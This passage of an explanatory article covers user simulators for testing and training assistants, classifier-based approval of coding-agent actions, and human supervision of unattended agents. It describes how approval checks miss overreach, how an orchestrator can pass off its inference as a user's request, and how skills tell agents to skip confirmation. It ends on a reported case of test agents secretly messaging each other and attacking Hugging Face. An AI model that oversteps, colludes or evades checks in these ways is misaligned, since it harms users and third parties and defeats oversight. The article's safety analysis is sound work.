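2. Collect conversations with real users, including different groups of customers and both easy and hard tasks. Use some to improve the simulator and keep the rest, from different people, for the test.
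3. Check that each simulated conversation preserves the task. Luo and Gao require a simulator to express every request in the original conversation, add none and leave unknown facts unknown. *SEATauBench* (2026) has useful labels for the errors, which separate those that helped the agent from those that hindered it.
4. Compare habits with those of real users, such as how much they reveal in the first message, how often they object and when they give up. Compare two groups of real users as well, to see how much variation is normal.
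5. Mix real and simulated conversations and ask people which are which. *VISTA* (2026) did this with three possible answers: human, bot or not sure. A natural conversation can still get the task wrong, so this can't replace the third step.
6. Run the same assistants with people and with the simulator. Compare their order, their success rates and the reasons they failed, separately for each group of customers and level of difficulty. Set the difficulty levels using runs that don't count towards the comparison.
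7. Break the simulator on purpose, for example by telling it to accept a refund of the wrong amount. If the scores don't fall, fix the measures first.
8. Repeat the test with the same assistant to see how much the results vary by chance, then with a different model playing the customer.
9. Repeat the human comparison when the simulator's model, the assistant or the customers change substantially.

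The sixth step needs more people than one might expect. If an assistant succeeds in 64 out of 100 independent conversations with people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) ≈ 9 percentage points. With that margin, a simulated success rate of 78% can be distinguished from the result with people, but 69% cannot. Halving the margin takes 400 conversations.

The shop owner is unlikely to pay for 400 conversations. She could use the simulator to find obvious faults and discard weak versions, then let a few dozen real customers try the best remaining version, with a person ready to take over. If it handles their returns well, she has a reason to continue the trial, but she will need more conversations to estimate its success rate reliably.

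## Training models on automated conversations

A developer who tests an assistant on a simulated customer that is unrealistically easy to deal with gets a misleading score. Training the assistant with that customer is riskier, because the assistant adapts to it. Developers take the risk because this kind of training needs far more conversations than they could pay people to have.

Developers train models on automated conversations in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Models write dialogues, a filter removes the bad ones, and the model being trained learns to write replies like those in the remaining dialogues. The second is reinforcement learning. The assistant has many conversations with a simulated user and receives a reward for each, a number that measures how well the whole conversation went. Training then makes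 the kinds of replies that led to high rewards more likely.

### Learning from dialogues that models wrote

*CAMEL* produced its 25,000 general conversations, in which one copy of gpt-3.5-turbo instructed another, partly to provide training data. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on these conversations, then added coding conversations, and finally maths and science problems with solutions.

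On HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, the fully trained model solved 14.0% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 10.5% for the original LLaMA-7B. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 57.9% at least once, compared with 36.5% for LLaMA-7B. This much larger gain only helps someone who can run tests to find the attempt that works.

These results don't show that the conversational format caused the improvement. The maths and science data consisted of single questions and answers, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which solved 69.4% of HumanEval in one attempt, was capable enough that a weaker model could learn a lot from its output in any format. A second LLaMA-7B trained on gpt-3.5-turbo's plain answers to the same tasks would have been a useful control.

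The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the model's answers before and after they added each dataset. They report that each dataset improved the model's answers in its subject. The improvement is clear for science, where the new version won 49 of 60 comparisons and lost 2, but not for code, where it won 10, lost 9 and drew 1.

Other projects in 2023 used the same idea on a larger scale. Baize used ChatGPT to write both sides of each conversation, starting from questions people had posted online. UltraChat used one copy of ChatGPT to play the user and another to answer, producing about 1.5 million dialogues. Both projects gave small open models some of ChatGPT's conversational style at low cost.

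Written dialogues play a smaller part in the 2025 and 2026 work on assistants that deal with users. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on only 33 of its own dialogues to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Other projects generate tasks instead of model answers. For example, *LOGIGEN* (2026) produces tasks whose results a program can verify, and the agent has to find its own way to solve them.

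### Giving credit to a single turn

For the shop's returns assistant, the reward could be 1 if the database ends up with the correct refund and 0 if it doesn't. A common training method called GRPO has the assistant attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. If four conversations earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the assistant's messages in the best conversation more likely, with a weight of +0.3, and those in the worst less likely, with a weight of −0.3. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

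This method's weakness is that it gives every message in a conversation the same credit. If the assistant asks an excellent question in turn two and issues the wrong refund in turn six, training discourages the question along with the refund.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate the value of each reply by simulating what would follow it:

1. The assistant writes a possible reply.
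2. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini with a private goal, continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. This happens several times, because the conversation could go in different directions.
3. A program scores each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the reply.

If h is the conversation so far, m the reply and f a simulated continuation, the reward is

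MR(m) = average over f of R(h + m + f),

where R is the task score plus a judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. The penalty is min(λ × tokens, 1), so a very long conversation loses at most one point.

In one example, the user wanted a Python function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately, but the function also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model asked about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program to the question. A test of the code gave both replies zero, since the program was wrong and the question contained no code. When two or three simulated turns were added, the question earned a much higher reward because it led to a correct program.

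Wu, Galley and colleagues tried looking one, two and three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally gave better results, but they considered two turns the best balance between benefit and cost.

CollabLLM trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The prompted model solved 12.5% of maths problems. Fine-tuning on conversations built from the highest-scoring replies raised this to 13.5%, and training on pairs of better and worse replies, generated afresh as the model improved, raised it to 16.5%. The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but this figure is relative. In absolute terms, the best-known gains are a few percentage points on tasks where the model still mostly failed.

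They then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, a prompted version or the trained version. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained version than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted version, whose repeated questions annoyed some participants. One participant complained that the trained version also asked for information they had already given. Still, the test shows that training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that real people prefer, at least for writing.

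### Does a more realistic user make a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. Three of the four simulators were chat models instructed to act as a person. The fourth was a chat model fine-tuned on the human messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

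Each training conversation had up to five exchanges. Two judging models scored it from 0 to 10, and GRPO used the average score as the reward. The judges could see the user's underlying goal, but the assistant couldn't.

The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and judges check it against a list of requirements. They also tested the assistants in conversations with a simulator that was new to all of them, and tested two of the assistants with people. In the table, a win rate of 50% means an assistant did no better than the untrained one.

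| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench win rate | Score with an unseen simulator | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | – | 61.1 | – |
| Prompted to act as a user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real person's first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 74.7 | – |
| Prompted, with varied personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 76.8 | – |
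| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

In the human test, 283 participants each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns, and at each turn chose between side-by-side replies from two assistants. Training with the simple prompted user gave no detectable benefit (the 95% confidence interval for the win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%). Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one, and chose it over the one trained with the prompted user 57.3% of the time.

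So the difference between those two simulators held with human users. A win rate of 58% is a modest gain, though, and people never tested the assistants trained with the better prompted users. The fine-tuned simulator's conversations also began with real people's messages, unlike the simple prompted user's, so some of its advantage may come from the opening. The opening can't explain all of it, because on WildBench the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of the time against the one whose prompted user had real openings. But WildBench comes from WildChat, and the fine-tuned simulator was trained on WildChat too, so the benchmark may favour it.

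The advantage was largest in creative writing, at about 13 percentage points more requirements met than with the simple prompted user. There was no significant difference in maths or coding. This makes sense because a maths answer is right or wrong however the user talks, whereas a story has to fit what the particular user wants. Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but didn't significantly help the prompted one.

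*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* found a much smaller effect. Its 1.5-billion-parameter assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training. When the same external judge gave the rewards, it met 39.8% after training with a prompted user and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned one, so almost all of the benefit came from training with a simulated user of either kind. The study used smaller models and opened every conversation with a real person's message, which removes one of the prompted user's disadvantages.

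The study's main contribution is to have the simulated user rate each reply, which removes the need for a separate judge and more than halves the computation. The resulting assistant met 41.4% of the requirements, about the same as with a judge. This is a good reduction, but the same model then plays the user and grades the replies, so training passes any flaw in its grading on to the assistant.

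A language model prompted to play the user can be good enough when it mostly has to supply facts. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gave an assistant detailed descriptions of photographs with up to 15 details removed from each. A simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

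When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training had taught it to ask better questions, not to guess what photographs usually contain.

In a preregistered test, 76 people tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering the assistant's questions. They got closer with the trained assistant, answered fewer questions and took less time. *CollabLLM* also used a prompted user and did well with people, on the same kinds of writing task where Suh and colleagues found no benefit. The two studies used different models and rewards, and only one showed people two assistants side by side, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results. Human data probably makes a simulated user more dependable for open-ended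 work, but a carefully designed reward may make up for some of what the simulated user lacks.

### Copied faults

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce its examples, including their mistakes. Many of *CAMEL*'s general conversations ended because the assistant had started giving instructions, so the training data for a model trained on all of them would contain many examples of this mistake. The maths, science and coding tests can't show whether the model learned to make it.

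A simple program can filter out many of these faults by discarding conversations that ended in role flipping or ran into the message limit, and by removing replies that only promise to do something. The developer should then count the same faults in the model's conversations before and after training, using the same judge both times.

The evidence for this check is indirect. In *CollabLLM*, training on selected replies raised a judge's rating of the assistant's interactivity on document tasks from 46 to 68 out of 100, so models pick up habits from the examples that developers choose. They probably pick up bad habits in the same way, but to show that the filter works, someone would have to train one model on filtered dialogues and another on unfiltered ones, then count the faults in each.

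### Loss of variety

If a simulated user always reacts the same way, an agent can learn that user's reactions instead of how to do the task. *LOGIGEN* demonstrates this by training two agents with the same simulator at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One agent's simulated user ran at 0.1, which made it nearly predictable, and the other's ran at 1.0. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner. When other models played the user, that agent performed worse, while the agent trained with the more varied user kept performing well.

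A developer who relied only on the training rewards would have chosen the wrong agent. To check for this problem, developers can regularly test the agent during training with simulators from other developers, and stop training or change the training simulator if the agent's scores on these tests fall while its training reward rises. Randomness is a crude source of variety. In Suh and colleagues' study, varied personas helped, but fine-tuning on real messages helped more.

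### Learning to please an easy user

The same kind of test can reveal when an assistant has adapted to an unrealistically cooperative customer. When the simple prompted user tested both assistants, the one trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7, so a developer would have thought them equally good. When the fine-tuned user tested them, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. People also found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user better.

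That is good evidence for testing with a different simulator, though it comes from one pair of assistants. The new simulator should also be of a different kind, because another chat model with similar instructions may be just as polite and patient, and its results may look just as reassuring.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this test on agents in *MIMESIS*, a study from Meta. They trained a user simulator on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it in 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. This makes it unlikely that the agents had only learned to suit their own simulator, but all nine test simulators were models, so the result still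 needs to be confirmed with people.

The model that judges the assistant's responses can also give high rewards too easily. Suh and colleagues trained with two judging models and scored WildBench with three others, so an assistant that had only learned the training judges' preferences would have gained little on the benchmark.

Making the simulated user more difficult doesn't reliably improve training. Bao and colleagues hid each sentence of the user's replies from the agent with a probability of 40%. When tested on τ²-bench with sentences hidden in the same way, the agent trained with these users succeeded 39.2% of the time, compared with 41.2% for an agent trained with the full replies. With ordinary users, the rates were 47.1% and 53.9%. M R and colleagues similarly found no clear benefit from training with impatient users, even when the assistant later faced impatient ones.

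One explanation is that GRPO doesn't identify which turn failed to make up for a lost sentence. Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write down, before each action, what the task required, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. Training then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. On booking tasks with hidden sentences, this raised a small model's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%. The result is promising, but three runs of one configuration in the same study differed by as much as 6.1 points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

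Even a realistic simulator can become less realistic as the assistant is trained. The simulator learned from people's responses to older assistants, and as the new assistant changes, its conversations go in directions that the simulator's training data didn't cover. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained on only two simulated turns at a time can't learn to ask a question that becomes useful in the fifth. They also suggest releasing the assistant to people from time to time and retraining the simulator on the new conversations, which brings back some of the reliance on human participants that simulation was supposed to avoid.

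## Letting a model approve another model's actions

Training an assistant well doesn't give it permission to change a shop's live database. Coding agents have usually obtained permission through approval prompts, and a busy developer may answer dozens or even hundreds of these a day. After a while, people tend to stop paying attention to the prompts, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of prompts.

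This figure alone doesn't show that the prompts are useless, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and a careful reviewer would accept most of it too. If 5 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, someone who judges every prompt correctly accepts 99.5% of them and stops all five dangerous actions, while someone who accepts every prompt without reading it stops none. To find out whether prompts work, researchers have to know which actions were dangerous and count how many of those actions people refused.

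Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who read least. The testers did not have their own work at stake, so real developers may be more careful.

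By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to decide. But users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the two rates measure somewhat different things.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they often approve actions without much thought. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because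 a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may also see more go wrong, so the association doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The data are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent developers in general, so the comparisons between groups are more useful than the exact percentages.

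### How auto mode decides

Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a classifier, which here is a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The published design has five steps:

1. A program applies fixed rules. Reading and searching files is allowed, and so are most edits to files inside the project, which the user can later review and undo.
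2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no to the remaining actions, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If this fast filter flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

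The last step works only if a person is there. In runs without one, Claude Code originally ended the process at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations of what it is doing. Anthropic left the explanations out because they can be persuasive but wrong, for example by stating that the user had already approved the action. The classifier also doesn't read the files and web pages that the agent has opened, since these may contain hostile instructions.

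In Anthropic's tests of alternative designs, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

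Later versions give the classifier some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the project, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes it the result.

### What the first tests found

Anthropic measured the check's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. The first column below uses 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. The second uses 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the third uses 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

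| Check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach let through | Artificial data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught.

The 17% is very uncertain because it represents only about 9 misses in 52. With p = 9/52 ≈ 0.173, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

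(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ (0.210 ± 0.109) / 1.074,

or roughly 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the check would let through about 17 dangerous ones, and anywhere from 9 to 30 would be consistent with the data. It would also block about 400 harmless actions and 83 dangerous ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. This is tolerable mainly because a block usually costs the agent another attempt and doesn't interrupt the person.

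The interval accounts only for chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier reads. A new set of cases might well produce more misses.

### Later and independent tests

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so having a tired person review the commands it allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

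Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But most users could choose their mode, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In a separate test, Apollo Research, a safety company, worked with Anthropic to attack the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it, though this average includes attacks Anthropic had already studied.

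The results are much worse when the user's request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions that followed. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which a rule allows without the classifier examining them. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did examine and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

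The researchers don't think this contradicts the 17% figure, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous, and requests in ordinary work are usually clearer. The result does suggest that how well an approving model works depends heavily on the quality of the brief. The test is also from April, before several changes to auto mode.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode against the researchers' own system, Caper. Of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. When the harm was in a program the command ran rather than in the command itself, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. These differences only roughly indicate auto mode's benefit, because the agent without approval ran in different software. The researchers also replaced Anthropic's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so they tested the design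 of auto mode, not the product customers use.

Caper runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed, and gives the record to an approving model before keeping the result. In one task, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the command was exactly what the user had requested. Caper blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the necessary part.

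With the rest of Claude Code unchanged, replacing auto mode's check with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. The second result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers built that test around the problem their system solves. In the researchers' own software, seeing the effects of commands also reduced the share of harmless tasks with a false block from 61.8% to 1.0%. As with reviewers of finished work, new evidence helped the approving model more than another opinion on the same text. A trial run can't help with actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

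### Whose consent is it?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Permission can be difficult to judge, as in one of the company's examples of overreach, where a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, and they can be on the user's own computer or on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern and tried to delete them.

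| Part of the action | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Remove some branches | The user's request |
| Remove only old ones | The user's request, though the agent decided what counted as old |
| Include branches on the server | The agent's inference |
| Select them by a pattern | The agent's choice of method |

The user may have meant only the local branches. Auto mode is supposed to block this deletion because the request was vague and the action is destructive and irreversible.

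An orchestrator can make its own inference look like a person's request. Suppose it receives the same request and tells a subagent to "delete every branch on the server that matches this pattern". This message appears where a person's messages normally go, so a check that reads only the subagent's conversation will find an explicit instruction for exactly this deletion, although no person gave one.

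Anthropic therefore has the classifier examine a task before the orchestrator hands it to a subagent, while it is still clear that a model wrote it. The classifier also checks the subagent's actions as they happen. It reviews them again at the end and adds a warning to the subagent's report if it finds a problem.

The same problem arises whenever a model plays the user. In *CAMEL*, the model playing the stock trader wrote all the user's messages. If the trading bot had worked and a check had treated those messages as the person's own, that model could have authorised real trades on behalf of someone who had supplied only a one-line idea. A partner can only pass on permission that a person has given. The program should therefore record who wrote each message, and the approving model should see the person's original words alongside any instruction that another model derived from them.

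According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must also name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch it will overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action. If the shop owner says "wait until I've looked at it before you deploy", the restriction holds until she lifts it, even if the agent concludes that she must have looked by now. But the classifier finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, so they can be lost when the program shortens a long history. The documentation recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

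### Cursor's figures

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

Cursor's 4% and Anthropic's 0.4% don't show which check is stricter, because they measure different things. Cursor's 4% is the share of actions reaching its classifier that were blocked, rightly or wrongly. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of ordinary actions that were wrongly blocked. The 7% is a share of whole conversations, so it isn't comparable with either.

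Cursor's developers tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from their own work and on artificial dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't say how many dangerous actions it let through. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether few interruptions mean the classifier is accurate or lenient.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this one can open files in the workspace, so it can look inside a script before the agent runs it. This may help with cases like the database update, but it also exposes the classifier to text that Anthropic deliberately keeps from its own. The developers also run the same case several times and treat mixed verdicts as a sign that the policy is unclear. This test takes little work, and other builders could copy it.

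### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

A third party can also weaken oversight without the user noticing. Agents can load "skills", files of reusable instructions for a particular kind of task, which people often copy from public collections. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million English skills from GitHub. About one in seventeen contained an instruction that loosened oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without confirmation or not to stop between tasks. About one in six contained an instruction that tightened it.

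Most of the loosening instructions look like conveniences, not attacks. For example, waiting for a person makes little sense in an automated test that runs overnight. But 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, so they would also apply when someone used the skill on a live shop. Skills that ran commands, installed software or used administrator rights were more likely to contain a loosening instruction, even when the researchers compared skills with similar amounts of text about oversight.

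The one-in-seventeen estimate comes from a trained classifier that examined only passages matching a list of phrases. The researchers estimate that the list caught about a third of the loosening instructions, so the true share is probably higher. They studied the text of the files and didn't test whether agents obey the instructions.

Under a few of these instructions, using the skill counts as approval for whatever it does. The orchestrator raised the same problem, but here the approval comes from a stranger's file instead of another model. The shop owner who loads a skill for publishing her website has probably not read every line, and its author can't consent for her. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the surrounding software enforces from those that exist only as instructions. A later instruction can cancel a checkpoint that isn't enforced, so the owner should use enforced rules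 for the decisions she has reserved for herself.

### Which actions need a person

A model can reasonably approve an action if the person's request clearly covers it, its effects are visible, and someone can undo it before it affects anyone else. For the tax repair, the division might look like this:

| Action | Who approves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's code | A fixed rule | Changes nothing |
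| Edit the formula in a working copy | A fixed rule | The owner can compare versions and undo it |
| Install a library that the project already lists | A model | Expected and easy to reverse |
| Run an unfamiliar script | A model, after a trial run in an isolated copy | The command doesn't show what the script does |
| Delete a test database that the agent created | A model | The agent's own temporary data |
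| Change the live database or checkout | The owner | Affects customers' money |
| Email customers or issue refunds | The owner | Nobody can fully take it back |
| Buy a tax service or use a new password | The owner | Commits her money or extends the agent's access |
| Send customer data to an unknown service | Nobody during the run | A fixed rule should block it |

The rule for edits should cover only the working copy, because some files take effect as soon as they change. The trial run needs a copy without real passwords or a connection to the live shop.

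Developers seem to want a similar boundary. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers caught few dangerous commands. That advice makes sense only if people read the requests, which is more likely when they get fewer of them.

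The request should also state what will happen in terms the shop owner can judge. She can check it against her brief if it reads "Change the tax on new orders from Norway, leave gift cards and past orders alone, and keep a backup of the current formula," but she learns very little from "Run the update script?"

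## Human supervision of conversations that no person takes part in

With her approval rules in place, the shop owner could let an AI user and a coding agent work on the tax repair while she sleeps. Suppose the agent reports in round nine that the new formula gives wrong totals when a Norwegian customer uses a discount code, and the AI user tells it to switch off discount codes for Norway. The test would still pass, because none of the accountant's 20 test orders has a discount code.

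If the owner had been answering the agent herself, she would have corrected this in a sentence. She would also have noticed that the goal had changed from charging the right tax to charging it on fewer kinds of order. When a customer complained a month later, she would have remembered the decision. Her brief reserved for her any decision that changes what a customer pays, but that helps only if the AI user recognises that the rule applies. When no person takes a turn, someone has to arrange in advance how mistakes will be corrected, changes of goal noticed early and decisions remembered.

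### What developers do while agents work

Developers who use coding agents already spend long stretches outside the conversation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work. Most had split the job into small, quick pieces, so they preferred to wait for the output.

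They talked most about reviewing, which they found hard. They understood the code less well because they hadn't written it, and after each correction they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. Many took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct or assuming the agent had followed its plan.

Agents have improved a lot since those interviews, but a newer study describes a similar pattern. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. They identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching (sending corrections), fixing things by hand, and updating the files that guide later work. While waiting, one developer planned the next task and another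 sometimes watched YouTube.

Park and colleagues then applied these stages to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads they collected 1,114 quotations about supervision, of which 366 were about reviewing and only 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The table gives examples of how they divided the work.

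| Arrangement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Delegated to agents or programs | Noticing that an agent is stuck; reviewing code and returning the faults; running a test after every edit |
| Shared | Agents make the routine checks before a person reviews; a program passes messages between two models, but freezes and alerts the developer if anything odd happens |
| Kept by the developer | Small fixes that would take longer to explain than to make; occasionally rewriting a risky function by hand |

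Developers delegated reviewing more than any other task. Some used models from several companies as reviewers, hoping they would miss different problems, and some gave each reviewer a single concern, such as security or missing tests. One developer rewrote risky functions to keep a mental map of the code, which partly replaces the memory they would have gained by taking part in the conversation.

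Neither study measured whether these habits lead to better software. Before asking for the drawings, Park and colleagues showed the participants an older model of supervision from research on autopilots and industrial robots, which may have influenced the stages the participants drew.

### Does the bottleneck move?

Suppose a person spends 10 minutes instructing an agent on each task and 20 minutes reviewing the result. In an eight-hour day she can handle 480 / 30 = 16 tasks. If an AI user does all the instructing, she can handle 480 / 20 = 24, which is 50% more. A faster AI user won't increase this gain, because reviewing now takes all her time.

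She can handle more tasks by delegating some of the reviewing to a model. If the model clears three-quarters of the results and she reads the rest, she can handle 96 tasks a day, but no person will have read the results of 72 of them. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the model misses, so someone also has to check the model's reviews.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how a woman with no formal training in software engineering used agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice. The agents wrote and reviewed the code. She supervised them by approving each feature's approach, trying the result in a private copy of the platform and deciding what to release. The agents had no access to the live data. The study draws on two interviews with her and six months of project records.

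Her automated checks failed in ways that were easy to miss. Several confirmed that steps in making a backup had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting an error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks didn't run and 88 of the other 90 passed, it would show 98% instead of 88%. The most damaging monitor classified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly "repaired" it, which disrupted the platform.

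Ferris and Bonilla conclude that adding a reviewer "moved rather than removed" part of the problem, because the operator then had to judge what each reviewer had actually examined. The operator dealt with this by deliberately recreating known failures and confirming that the tests caught them. This is one person's project, and she helped design the system she was describing, but the faults appear in the records as well as in her account.

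They also cite a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000, and another whose agents wrote code faster than people could review it. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and single cases, but it suggests that automating the instructions moves much of the bottleneck to reviewing. Total human time can still fall, as in the calculation above. It falls most where a reliable test can replace human review, or where a careful plan prevents faults that someone would otherwise have to find.

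### A conversation that nobody had set up

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But many of the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a service they used to install software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test.

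METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. No person directed the conversation, and OpenAI didn't recognise what was happening until after the attack, although its staff had seen several warning signs. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

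| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
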